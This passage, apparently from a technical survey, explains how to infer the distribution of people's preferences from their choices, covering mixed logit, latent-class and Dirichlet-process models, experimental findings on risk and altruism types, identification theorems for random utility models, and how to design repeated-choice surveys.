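P(AA | a) = (a + 1) / (2 × (2a + 1))

This gives 0.429, 0.333 and 0.273 for the three values of a. BB has the same probability as AA, by symmetry.

Suppose ten people choose twice each, and five pick AA and five pick BB. The probability of this result is the tenth power of the figures above, or 0.000209 for the polarised population, 0.000017 for the even one and 0.000002 for the indifferent one. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives the posterior. The table also shows the posterior if all ten people had picked A once and B once.

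| a | Chance that a person's second choice matches the first | Posterior after ten matching pairs | Posterior after ten mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.857 | 0.916 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.545 | 0.010 | 0.957 |

A newcomer picks A. Like a single marble from a new bag, this choice gives no information about a, so the probability that the newcomer picks A again is 0.916 × 0.857 + 0.074 × 0.667 + 0.010 × 0.545 = 0.84. It would have been 0.69 before the learner saw the ten, and 0.55 if the learner had seen ten mixed pairs instead.

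Real groups give less consistent results. If seven of the ten pairs match and three are mixed, the most probable value of a is 1, and the forecast for a second A is 0.67, almost what it was at the start. The three mixed pairs largely offset the seven matching ones because, in a comparison of the two extreme values of a, one mixed pair counts against polarisation about two and a half times as strongly as one matching pair counts for it.

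The family of distributions also limits what the learner can discover. The average of Beta(a, a) is always one half, so ten people who all chose AA would produce the same posterior on a as five who chose AA and five who chose BB. The learner would conclude that the population was polarised when everyone in it liked A, and would still give the next newcomer a 0.50 probability of choosing A first. The marbles model avoids this problem by letting the average vary too.

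### What a wrong shape costs

A person's choice probabilities change with prices, so the learner usually needs a distribution of utilities or taste parameters rather than of those probabilities. A poor choice of shape for this distribution can make its forecasts inaccurate.

Suppose half of a population values A at 2 units more than B and the other half values it at 2 units less. With softmax and β = 1, someone in the first half chooses A with probability 0.88 and someone in the second half with probability 0.12. After a newcomer has chosen A once, the probability that they choose it again is (0.88² + 0.12²) / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.79.

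A learner who assumed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put it at about 0.70. This distribution places 38 per cent of people within one unit of indifference, where the real population has nobody. The learner therefore gives substantial weight to the possibility that the A came from someone who barely cares.

A learner who fitted the normal to pairs of choices would do better, because the standard deviation could rise from 2 to about 3.4. The forecast for a second choice of A would then be correct, but other forecasts would be wrong. Suppose A becomes more expensive, which lowers its utility by 4 for everyone. Its true share of choices falls from 50 per cent to 6 per cent, but the wider normal predicts 15 per cent. This is because 12 per cent of the people in the fitted distribution prefer A by more than 4 units, while nobody in the real population does.

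A single normal distribution can represent a population in which most people have strong and opposite tastes, but not one in which nobody is near the middle. When fitted to such a population, it assigns probability to tastes more extreme than anyone holds.

### Normal, lognormal and bounded distributions

Most modellers still start with the normal distribution. A second work called *Hierarchical models*, a chapter in an online book about economic experiments, recommends starting with the multivariate version. Its covariances let the learner use a choice that reveals one taste to infer another. CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide to software for fitting mixed logits, gives an example using choices between hypothetical train trips. The estimated correlation between disliking changes of train and disliking less comfortable carriages is 0.35, so a new person who pays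 to avoid a change is more likely than average to pay for comfort too.

The same example shows how a normal distribution fails when everyone's taste has the same sign. The dislike of an extra hour's travel has a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Taken literally, this means that 11 per cent of travellers would choose the slower of two otherwise identical trains. A few people may prefer a longer journey, but a normal distribution would imply that some do even if nobody did, because its tails extend without limit in both directions.

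A lognormal distribution prevents this by making the logarithm of the taste parameter normal, so the parameter itself is always positive. It suits the dislike of delay or expense, where the modeller is sure of the sign. But it has a long upper tail. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation as the train example gives one traveller in a hundred a dislike of delay more than four times the average. It also rules out anybody who is indifferent to time, and it can't represent a taste that is positive for some people and negative for others.

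Other distributions limit values at both ends. The Beta distribution keeps a weight between 0 and 1, as does a suitably transformed normal distribution. The software that CRAN documents also offers uniform and triangular distributions, and a normal that turns negative values into zeros. This last distribution would make the 11 per cent indifferent to travel time, which is easier to believe. Uniform and triangular distributions that run from zero to twice the mean have only one parameter, which sets both the average and the spread. The standard deviation of such a triangular distribution is always about 41 per cent of its mean, so using it assumes how much people differ and can't reveal that they nearly agree.

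Bounds at zero also cause trouble when the modeller divides one taste by another to express it in money. CRAN's guide does this with data on journeys between Freetown and its airport, where ferries, helicopters, water taxis and hovercraft had all had fatal accidents. It assumes that travellers' sensitivities to cost and to the risk of death follow triangular distributions bounded at zero. Dividing the risk sensitivity by the cost sensitivity gives the implied value each traveller puts on avoiding one death, which averages about $609,000. The highest individual value is $3.1 million, which results from dividing by a cost sensitivity close to zero. If a few travellers' cost sensitivities had been even closer to zero, their values could have dominated the average.

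### Types, mixtures and an open-ended number of groups

None of these distributions suits a population made of separate camps. The most direct alternative is to assume K types of people, each with its own taste parameters. If π_k is the share of type k, the probability of one person's choices is

P(c₁, …, c_T) = Σ_k π_k × P(c₁ | w_k) × … × P(c_T | w_k)

Economists call this a finite mixture model, and marketing researchers call it a latent class model. The two camps at +2 and −2 are an example with K = 2. Types are easy to describe and can capture a small minority that an average would hide. They can also have different functional forms, as in the subpopulations of Chajewska and Koller. The model's weakness is that everyone within a type has identical tastes. It can represent a newcomer who lies between two types only as a probabilistic blend of them, and with more data the learner will usually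 settle on one. The modeller also has to decide how many types there are.

Replacing each point with a small normal distribution allows people of the same type to differ. Scaccia and Marcucci, in *Bayesian Flexible Modelling of Mixed Logit Models*, point out that such a mixture of normals reduces to the ordinary normal when it has one component, and to a set of discrete types when the spread within each component shrinks to zero.

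They tried it on a survey about buses in Urbino, Italy, where 50 people each made 15 choices between hypothetical services. For the time between buses, the mixture gave the same distribution as a single normal. But for the hours of operation, the single normal had a mean of 0.53, while the two-component mixture put 84 per cent of people around 0.66 and 16 per cent around 0.04. The second group apparently didn't care whether buses ran early in the morning or late at night. This is plausible, but 16 per cent of 50 is only eight people, and the standard deviation of the estimated share was 9 percentage points.

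Mixtures are flexible enough to approximate almost any continuous distribution, which makes their components hard to interpret. Two normals can fit a single lopsided hump very well, so finding two components doesn't prove there are two kinds of people. Scaccia and Marcucci fixed the number of components in advance, and when they allowed three, the group that didn't care about running hours split in two.

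A Dirichlet-process prior does not fix the number of types in advance. Each new person joins an existing type with probability proportional to the number of people already in it, or starts a new type with probability proportional to a constant, γ. Suppose the learner has sorted ten people into a type of six and a type of four, and γ is 1. Before any of the eleventh person's choices are observed, that person has probability 6/11 of belonging to the first type, 4/11 of belonging to the second, and 1/11 of belonging to a new type. The model can therefore accommodate a newcomer unlike anyone in the data, which a model with fixed types cannot. But the expected number of types under the prior also grows with the number of people. With γ = 1, it is about three for ten people and seven or eight for a thousand. The number of types a learner finds therefore depends partly on γ and the number of people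 studied, so it is not a reliable count of the kinds of people in the world.

### Using what is known about a person

The clerk selling train tickets may know that a newcomer is a student or is wearing a suit. The usual way to use such traits is to let the population mean depend on them:

w_i = μ + Γ × z_i + e_i

Here z_i lists person i's traits, Γ contains the amount by which each trait shifts each taste, and e_i is the part of person i's tastes that the traits don't explain. The learner now treats people as exchangeable only if they have the same traits. In a model with types, traits can also change the probability of belonging to each type.

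Harrison and Rutström (2008), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, used this method to study choices between lotteries by participants at the University of Central Florida. For participants who follow expected utility theory, a sum of money x has utility x^r, and people with r below 1 avoid risk. Harrison and Rutström made r a linear function of age, sex, ethnicity, grades and whether the person studied business. For a 20-year-old man with good grades who is neither Black nor Hispanic and doesn't study business, the estimates give an r of about 1.05. For an otherwise identical woman, they give 0.78. He would value an even chance of winning $20 at just over $10, and she would value it at about $8. The model can make these predictions before either person has chosen anything. However, it has no equivalent of e_i, so it gives everyone with the same listed traits the same r.

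Less obvious tastes can vary with people's traits. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people to choose between explanations of why an algorithm had shown them an advertisement or decided on their loan application. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking more strongly preferred specific reasons, such as the name of a website they had visited, over general ones.

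Even so, traits often predict an individual's preferences poorly. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, measured the personality, cognitive skills, age, sex, income and field of study of students in Zurich. Together these explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in whether the students repaid another person's trust. Suppose that traits account for 6 per cent of the variance in how much people prefer A to B, and that this preference is normally distributed across the population with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Learning that a newcomer's traits are one standard deviation more favourable to A than average raises the probability that they choose A from 0.50 to just under 0.58. Seeing them choose A once instead raises it from 0.50 to 0.70.

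### Kinds of risk-taker

Economists have most often used finite mixtures to study choices between gambles. In expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses, give losses more weight than equal gains, and distort the probabilities.

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) fitted mixtures to three experiments with real money, two in Switzerland and one in China. In all three, roughly 80 per cent of people distorted probabilities substantially. The other 20 per cent weighted probabilities almost correctly and behaved much as if they were maximising their average winnings. The model assigned nearly every participant to one of the two types with a probability close to 1.

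Harrison and Rutström found a more even division among 158 people who made 9,311 choices. Expected utility theory had a share of 0.55, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.69, and prospect theory had 0.45. Fitted alone to all the choices, prospect theory implied that people gave losses 1.38 times the weight of gains and treated a 10 per cent chance as if it were 12 per cent. In the mixture, these estimates rose to 5.78 and 17 per cent. The estimate of 5.78 is imprecise, with an interval from 2.6 to 9.0, but the change is in the direction one would expect if the single model had been averaging over two kinds of behaviour.

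Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor found an even sharper change in field experiments in developing countries. When they used either expected utility theory or prospect theory alone, people appeared to avoid risk. When they allowed both, people following expected utility theory avoided risk and people following prospect theory sought it.

The 80 per cent and the 45 per cent are not rival estimates of the same quantity. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper divide people into types, whereas Harrison and Rutström divide choices. Their model mixes the two theories afresh at every decision:

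P(c₁, …, c_T) = Π_t [π × P(c_t | theory 1) + (1 − π) × P(c_t | theory 2)]

They did this so that the same person could follow one theory for some gambles and the other for the rest. But a learner can infer a newcomer's type from past choices only if the mixture is over people. If each person instead drew their taste afresh from the camps at +2 and −2 for every choice, a newcomer who had picked A fifty times would still pick it next time with probability 0.50.

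### Kinds of altruist

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk used a mixture over people to study generosity. Students each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and repeated them three months later. In some of the choices, the stranger had first done something kind or unkind. The utility function is a weighted average of the student's own money and the stranger's. The weight on the stranger's money can depend on whether the student has more or less than the stranger and on how the stranger has behaved. If this weight is θ, the student will pay up to θ / (1 − θ) dollars to give the stranger one more dollar.

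The researchers left out 14 of the 174 students who attended both sessions because their choices were too inconsistent to fit. Taken together, the other 160 would on average pay 33 cents to give the stranger a dollar when ahead and about 10 cents when behind. This average does not reflect the students who paid to make the stranger poorer, up to a fifth of the group at some prices. Because the model put a positive weight on the stranger's money, it could only treat these choices as mistakes.

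Three types described the students better. Moderate altruists, about half of them, would pay 15 cents to give someone else a dollar when ahead and 7 cents when behind. Strong altruists, 35 to 40 per cent, would pay 86 and 19 cents. The remaining tenth or so disliked being behind and would spend 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone richer. None of the types was purely selfish, although simulations showed that the method would have found a selfish type if there had been one.

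They chose the number of types by how clearly each student could be assigned to one. After fitting, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each student belongs to each type, and entropy measures how far these probabilities are from 0 and 1. Their criterion divides the entropy by the improvement in fit over a single type, and three types gave the lowest value. With two or four types, the estimated preferences also changed significantly between the sessions.

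Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, looked for types among 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. They used a simplified relative of the Dirichlet process that groups people by their raw choices, without a utility function. The researcher sets a maximum distance between a person and the centre of a group, and anyone further than this from every centre starts a new group. Three groups appeared in each of four data sets, but they were not the same three groups found in the student study.

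| Study | Who was studied | Types and shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper | Three experiments in Switzerland and China | Distort probabilities, about 80%; close to maximising average winnings, about 20% |
| Harrison and Rutström | 158 people at a US university | Expected utility, 55% of choices; prospect theory, 45% of choices |
| Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk | 160 students in Zurich | Moderately altruistic, about 50%; strongly altruistic, 35–40%; averse to being behind, about 10% |
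| Fehr and colleagues | 1,731 Swiss residents | Averse to inequality, 45–53%; altruistic, 30–42%; mainly selfish, 10–24% |

### Whether the types are real

Researchers who favour types often cite how cleanly people fall into them, which is weaker evidence than it seems because the same thing can happen in a population with no types. Suppose the preference for A over B is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and a learner describes the population with two types, at +2 and −2, and watches everyone choose 100 times. Someone whose true preference is +0.5 will pick A about 62 times. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by e², or 7.4, and each B divides them by the same amount, so 24 more As than Bs put the odds at e⁴⁸ to 1. The learner would be sure that this person picks A with a probability of 0.88, when the true probability is 0.62. Across the whole population,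 it would be in doubt about the type of fewer than one person in a hundred.

Clean assignment therefore shows that the learner has a lot of data on each person and has assumed no variation within types. A better check is whether people within a type behave alike. When Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk also fitted each student separately, the weights on the stranger's money clustered around the values for the three types, though with considerable variation. The effects of kind and unkind treatment showed no clustering.

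Their repeat session three months later gave a similar result. The model was almost certain of nearly every student's type in both sessions, yet it gave only 76 per cent of them the same type twice. That is well above the roughly 42 per cent expected by chance with shares of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. But the other quarter of students either changed their preferences between sessions or were never as clear-cut as the model made them look. The smallest type was the least stable, with 56.5 per cent of its members in the second session having belonged to it in the first.

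Finding the same groups in several data sets is a stronger argument. Fehr and colleagues found the same three groups four times. When they asked for four or five groups, the extra groups mostly contained under 2 per cent of people. Asking for only two gave unstable results, merging selfish people with inequality-averse people in one data set and with altruists in another. These results may differ from the student study's because students really do differ from the public, as other research has found less aversion to inequality among young and highly educated people. A learner who applied the student types to the general population would still make bad predictions.

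The choice of categories affects the results even when the people are the same. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk applied their own types to 92 Austrian students from an earlier study and classed about 30 per cent as moderate altruists, 32 per cent as strong altruists and 5 per cent as people who disliked being behind. The original study had found the behaviour of 49 per cent consistent with selfishness. Its categories could overlap, so the two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other. Several other experiments have also reported that around half of people are selfish. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk suspect that many of these people were moderate altruists who would have been generous if giving had cost them less.

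Types do well at prediction, which matters most for the present task. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk used the students' choices to predict whether they would repay trust in a new game. Adding predictions based on the three types to the personality and background measures raised the explained variation from 5.9 to 34.9 per cent. Adding each student's own estimated preferences as well raised it only to 37.4 per cent, even though this required 640 preference parameters instead of 12. The type-based predictions were badly wrong for students who disliked being behind, who were expected almost never to repay trust but did so about as often as the moderate altruists.

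Fehr and colleagues got a similar result when they predicted choices left out of the fitting. A model with three types exactly predicted 66.5 to 72.5 per cent of these choices, depending on the data set, compared with 67.9 to 70.4 per cent for individually fitted preferences. A machine-learning method based on decision trees reproduced at least 96.8 per cent of the choices it had trained on but predicted no more than 33 per cent of the new ones.

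In these comparisons, three types do better than one average person and about as well as fitting everyone separately. The comparisons don't include a hierarchical model with a continuous distribution, which would be harder to beat. Separate fits treat people's mistakes as part of their preferences, whereas a hierarchical model moves uncertain estimates towards the population average. *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes* (Richard, 2022) cites earlier work in which this adjustment predicted risky choices better than separate fits did. Types may do well against separate fits because they also average out noise.

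Richard also found that preferences may vary in fewer dimensions than modellers assume. In an experiment in Moldova, 139 people made 70 choices between gambles, some with prizes worth a week's average salary. A model that gave everyone the same utility function for money but let probability distortion vary between people predicted as well as a model that let both vary. Predictions were much worse when the model assumed that everyone distorted probabilities in the same way. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper also found that people differ in how they treat probabilities, but Richard's model treats these differences as continuous.

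Some apparent differences in taste may come from confusion about the options. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) had 300 people choose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for someone else. One group saw the amounts directly, and the other had to work them out from sums. Those who had to do the sums responded less to changes in the amounts and chose the other person more often. The same people showed a similar shift when they only had to say which of two numbers was larger, a task in which generosity plays no part. Softmax allows for inconsistent choices, but its errors pull choices towards 50:50, whereas this kind of confusion can favour one option. Witzig concludes that estimates of social preferences, and the sorting of people into types, are probably biased when they ignore this confusion.

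The mixture of normals can represent both views, so fitting it to data can test which is right. If the types are real, the spread within each component should stay small compared with the distance between them as each person makes more choices. If tastes vary continuously, the components will widen and overlap, and the learner's inference about the person at +0.5 will no longer be certain.

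## Collecting choices that can reveal the distribution

Some facts about a population can't be learned however many people the learner observes, because different populations would produce exactly the same data. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. When each person chooses once between A and B, the overall share of A is identified but the degree of polarisation is not, just as drawing one marble from each bag doesn't show how uniform each bag is.

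### Asking the same person twice

If each person makes one choice, A gets half the choices in the population with two camps, whose members choose A with probability 0.88 or 0.12. A also gets half in a population where everyone is indifferent and picks at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third population with the same result, in which nobody has a preference they would state freely, but the survey forces them to pick something.

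A second choice by the same person separates the camps from the indifferent population. Two strangers disagree half the time in either. An indifferent person also gives two different answers half the time, but a member of one of the camps does so with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly. Score A as +1 and B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's long-run average score. Then

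P(two strangers disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ / 2

For the camps, the gap is 0.29, so τ is 0.58. For the indifferent population, both are zero. The formula holds for any shape of distribution, but it requires a person's two answers to be independent given their tastes. If people repeat their first answer out of habit, an indifferent population will look polarised.

Leaving a longer interval between the questions reduces this problem but gives tastes time to change. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) models people who draw a new utility function in each period, with any degree of correlation over time. In their application, this model could explain the population's behaviour, while fixed utility functions could not. When tastes change, τ measures only the disagreement that lasts from one question to the next.

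A "no preference" option separates indifferent people from people who would rather not choose, which repeated questions can't do. The difference matters if the newcomer will be free not to choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested repeated questions and the extra option on simulated data, with 512 single forced choices per question, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and as many answers with the extra option as repeated pairs. With single forced choices alone, their method did little better than chance at sorting questions into those with lasting disagreement, those with only noise and those on which many people had no preference. With both additions, it sorted them reliably. Their formal guarantee requires far more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs for 95 per cent confidence on one question with the gaps used in the simulation.

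### Two populations that no menu separates

With four options, two populations can have the same choice frequencies on every possible menu and still support opposite forecasts. The economist Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. Caradonna and Turansick retell it in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (2024) with an apple (a), a banana (b), cherries (c) and a dragonfruit (d).

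| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Population 2 | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

There are 11 menus with at least two fruits. If a menu includes both the apple and the banana, each gets half the choices. If it includes only one of them, everybody takes that one. The only remaining menu offers cherries and dragonfruit, and each gets half the choices. These shares are the same in both populations, so a learner could offer each menu to a million different people without finding out which population they came from.

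If a newcomer picks the apple over the banana, they will certainly take cherries over dragonfruit in population 1 and dragonfruit over cherries in population 2. A third population, with a quarter of its members holding each of the four rankings, also produces the same menu shares, but in that population the newcomer's first choice does not help predict the second.

The menu shares show how many people prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not how many have both preferences. Asking each person both questions reveals that number. If the learner knows that the population is 1 or 2 and that nobody makes mistakes, one person's two answers are enough to tell which population it is.

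Block and Marschak showed around 1960 that with three or fewer options, menu shares determine the distribution of rankings uniquely. For larger sets, Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, shows that the shares fail to determine the distribution exactly when the population contains two rankings that have the same options in the top group but different orders both within that group and below it. Any population in which every ranking of four or more options occurs meets this condition. Turansick also proves that when the shares don't determine the distribution, they don't determine which rankings exist in the population either, as with Populations 1 and 2, which have no rankings in common.

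Caradonna and Turansick show that all the ambiguity comes from swapping the lower parts of two such rankings, which is how population 1 becomes population 2. A series of these swaps can turn any population into any other with the same menu shares, though some swaps may move only part of a group.

A learner can guarantee a unique answer by assuming that certain rankings never occur, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the fraction of rankings such an assumption can allow falls rapidly to zero as options are added. Linking each person's choices across menus is safer. Lin (2020) points out in *Random Non-Expected Utility* that the joint distribution of these choices determines the distribution of preferences, whatever those preferences are.

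### Rankings and groups

Asking people to rank several options is a compact way to collect linked choices, but the rankings have to be long enough. *MoPLEx* (2026), a paper on finding groups of people with different preferences, notes that populations 1 and 2 also produce the same distribution of rankings when each person ranks any three of the fruits, so people must rank all four to distinguish the populations.

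The paper draws on a result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016). A Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking through repeated softmax choices, picking the best option first, then the best of the rest, and so on. If a population contains k groups, each with its own model, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options aren't always enough to tell the groups apart. Two groups therefore need at least four options, and three groups need at least six.

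For two groups, this warning applies only to exceptional cases. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data determine the groups except at parameter values that a random draw would have zero probability of hitting. The result covers both pairwise comparisons and full rankings. If a population is close to one of the exceptions, learning its groups would still take a lot of data, and Zhao, Piech and Xia advise caution in interpreting fitted groups. In simulations with two to four groups, *MoPLEx* found that longer rankings let a small language model recover the true groups.

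### Overlapping trade-offs

The fruits were only labels, so a person's view of apples implied nothing about their view of cherries. Trains have features such as fares, speeds and seats. If utility is a weighted sum of these features, the same weights apply to many different choices. A well-chosen menu can then provide information that would otherwise require a second question.

Suppose half of all passengers value arriving an hour sooner at £15 and the other half at £5, and the same is true of a window seat. In one population, the people who value speed more also value the seat more, while in another they value it less. If the learner offers some people the faster train for £10 and others the window seat for £10, half of each group accept in both populations. Offering the two together for £25 distinguishes the populations. In the first, half the passengers value the package at £30 and buy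 it, while in the second everyone values it at £20 and nobody buys it.

*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) uses the theorem behind this example: the distributions of all weighted sums of several tastes determine the tastes' joint distribution. If a survey asks each person one question, and every question trades either speed or seats against money, the answers can't show whether the two tastes are related. The survey also needs questions about packages, or questions that trade speed directly against seats.

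Lotteries can combine two questions in a similar way. Each person could choose one of four tickets, which give an even chance of apple or cherries, apple or dragonfruit, banana or cherries, or banana or dragonfruit. Someone who follows expected utility theory takes the ticket with their preferred fruit from each pair. Population 1 therefore divides between apple–cherries and banana–dragonfruit, and population 2 between the other two. Gul and Pesendorfer used this idea in 2006 to prove that choices among lotteries determine the distribution of preferences if everyone follows the theory. Lin extends the theorem to people who are averse to disappointment, but shows that it fails for another modest departure from expected utility once there are four or more prizes. Since many participants in the risk experiments distorted probabilities, asking a second question is usually better than using lotteries.

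The main result for the mixed logit comes from *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012), which proves that choice data determine the distribution of taste parameters without any assumption about its shape, even if the options' features vary only over a tiny range. This is compatible with Turansick's result, which concerns a fixed set of options, because Fox and colleagues get extra information by changing the options.

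If the price of A in the earlier example rises enough to lower its utility by 2 for everyone, A's share drops from 50 per cent to 26 per cent in the population with two camps and to 12 per cent in the indifferent population. But A's share would also drop to 26 per cent in an indifferent population that was about half as sensitive to price. A second price rise of the same size distinguishes these explanations, because A's share then falls to 6 per cent in the population with two camps and 11 per cent in the less sensitive one.

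The theorem establishes what unlimited data would reveal, but learning from a finite sample can be slow. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that under Fox and colleagues' conditions, the share of people whose taste lies below a given value is only irregularly identified. This means that the error in estimating it shrinks more slowly than usual as the sample grows. At the usual rate, four times as much data halves the error. If no shape is assumed for the distribution, estimating how many passengers value an hour at more than £20 can therefore take a very large sample.

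Sometimes the learner has only total sales. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) shows that what these reveal depends on the functional form of utility. If two goods are substitutes and utility is a weighted sum of their quantities, each buyer spends everything on whichever good is better value to them. Buyers with different weights switch goods at different relative prices, so total spending across all relative prices reveals the whole distribution of weights. Under Cobb–Douglas utility, each buyer spends a fixed share of income on each good, so total sales reveal only the income-weighted average of these shares. A polarised population can therefore produce the same total sales at every price as a uniform one with the same average.

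### Strong tastes and careless choices

Under softmax, choice probabilities depend only on utility multiplied by β. A person who prefers A by 4 units with β = 0.5 chooses it with probability 0.88, as does a person who prefers it by 2 units with β = 1. Their choices can't distinguish them, whatever menus they are offered, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

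Expressing tastes in money, as CRAN's guide does, avoids this problem because β cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is identified only if the price varies. One passenger might value an hour at £30 and have a β of 0.1 per pound, while another values it at £20 and has a β of 0.2.

| Extra fare for the fast train | Values an hour at £30, β = 0.1 | Values an hour at £20, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
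| £20 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| £30 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Choices at a single fare of £10 can't distinguish the noisier passenger with the stronger taste from the steadier one with the weaker taste, but choices at higher fares can. A low β per pound remains ambiguous, because the passenger may be careless or may be rich enough not to mind a few pounds. This ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts of similar purchases, but it matters if the newcomer will be choosing more carefully than usual.

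Differences in carelessness can also distort the estimated population. Suppose everyone values an hour at £30, but half have a β of 0.1 and half a β of 0.02. At a fare of £10, the careless half buy the fast ticket with probability 0.60. A learner who assumes that β is 0.1 for everyone will conclude that these people value an hour at £14, and will wrongly report two groups with different tastes.

Questions with an obviously better answer help to measure noise separately. If two trains are identical except that one costs £10 less, the value of time doesn't affect the choice, and the two halves pick the cheaper train with probabilities 0.73 and 0.55. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) supports using such questions. When options differ in only one respect, it attributes the variation in choices to mistakes, and in its model, mistakes on different choices are never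 negatively correlated. The weakness is that people may be more careful with easy comparisons than with hard ones. Response times may also be informative, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists two 2026 papers that use response times to estimate preferences.

### Which menus to offer, and to whom

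A learner that only records the choices people happen to make may predict well and still know little about their preferences. If a train that saves an hour has always cost £2 extra, nearly everybody has bought it, and the clerk can forecast the next sale without knowing whether passengers value an hour at £25 or £50. But the clerk needs to know this to predict sales if the extra charge rises to £40. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves a general version of this problem. From pairs it did not select, a learner can efficiently learn to predict further choices between similar pairs, but for many kinds of data it can't recover the weights in the utility function, even if nobody makes mistakes. A learner that selects the pairs can do both. The prices offered should therefore cover the range in which people switch from the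 fast train to the slow one.

The best menus also depend on what the learner has to predict. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient set of menus for someone who has a fixed ranking and makes no mistakes. For a shop with ten products, one menu with all ten and the option of buying nothing is enough to learn a customer's favourite, if they would buy anything at all. Learning every product the customer would be willing to buy takes ten menus, each pairing one product with the option of buying nothing. The single large menu doesn't show what the customer would do if their favourite were sold out.

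The learner also has to know who saw which menu. Suppose a clerk mentions the fast train only to the 20 per cent of passengers who ask about it, and 90 per cent of those buy it. If asking is unrelated to taste, 90 per cent of all passengers prefer the fast train at that fare. Otherwise, the true share could be anywhere from 18 per cent, if nobody else wants it, to 98 per cent, if everybody else does. Assigning menus at random avoids this problem. For menus that were not assigned at random, *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) gives a method for calculating such bounds. The method matches each kind of preference to the observed choices it could have produced, and it requires a record of how often each menu appeared.

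### More people or more choices each

A survey of several hundred questions can ask several hundred people one question each, or a few dozen people many questions each. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that if each person makes t choices between A and B, the learner can estimate the first t moments of the distribution of p, the personal probability of choosing A. One choice per person gives the mean, and a second adds the variance.

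Two populations can share several moments but have different distributions of preferences. Suppose that in one, half the people choose A with probability 0.25 and half with probability 0.75. In the other, an eighth always choose A, an eighth never do, and the rest choose it with probability 0.5. With up to three choices per person, each pattern of answers is as common in one population as in the other. With four, 21 per cent of people in the first population split their choices evenly, compared with 28 per cent in the second. After a newcomer has chosen A three times, the probability of a fourth A is 0.73 in the first population and 0.79 in the second. In general, t choices per person are enough to forecast a newcomer's first t answers to the same question, but forecasts of later answers depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

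Adding more people does not make up for having too few choices from each person. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with t choices per person, every method has an average error above 1/(4t) on some population, however many people take part. The error is the average distance that people's estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true distribution. The best methods come within a constant factor of this limit when t is small. Treating each person's observed share of As as their true probability does much worse. For instance, when indifferent people choose twice, a quarter choose A both times and a quarter choose B both times, so the raw shares make the population look polarised.

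We can calculate the effect of dividing a fixed number of choices for the Beta distributions used earlier. Suppose the population is polarised, with a = 0.2, and the learner has 48 choices to distinguish it from a nearly indifferent population, with a = 5. The odds below are calculated from the average logarithm of the evidence.

| People | Choices each | Typical odds for the polarised population |
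|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 200 to 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 1,600 to 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4,200 to 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 7,800 to 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 7,700 to 1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions, and there is none beyond six. The table also makes small groups look better than they are, because it assumes that the learner already knows A and B are equally popular overall. When the learner has to estimate A's overall share from the same data, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 48 people choosing once each, and 18 with six people choosing eight times each. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which most people answer once, to estimate the average, and a smaller group answers repeatedly, to estimate the spread.

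When people's tastes can differ in many ways, each person has to answer more questions. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) considers users who each have an ideal product, described by d features, and prefer products closer to it. If each user makes far fewer than d comparisons, no method can locate a user's ideal product, even if we already know how users judge distance.

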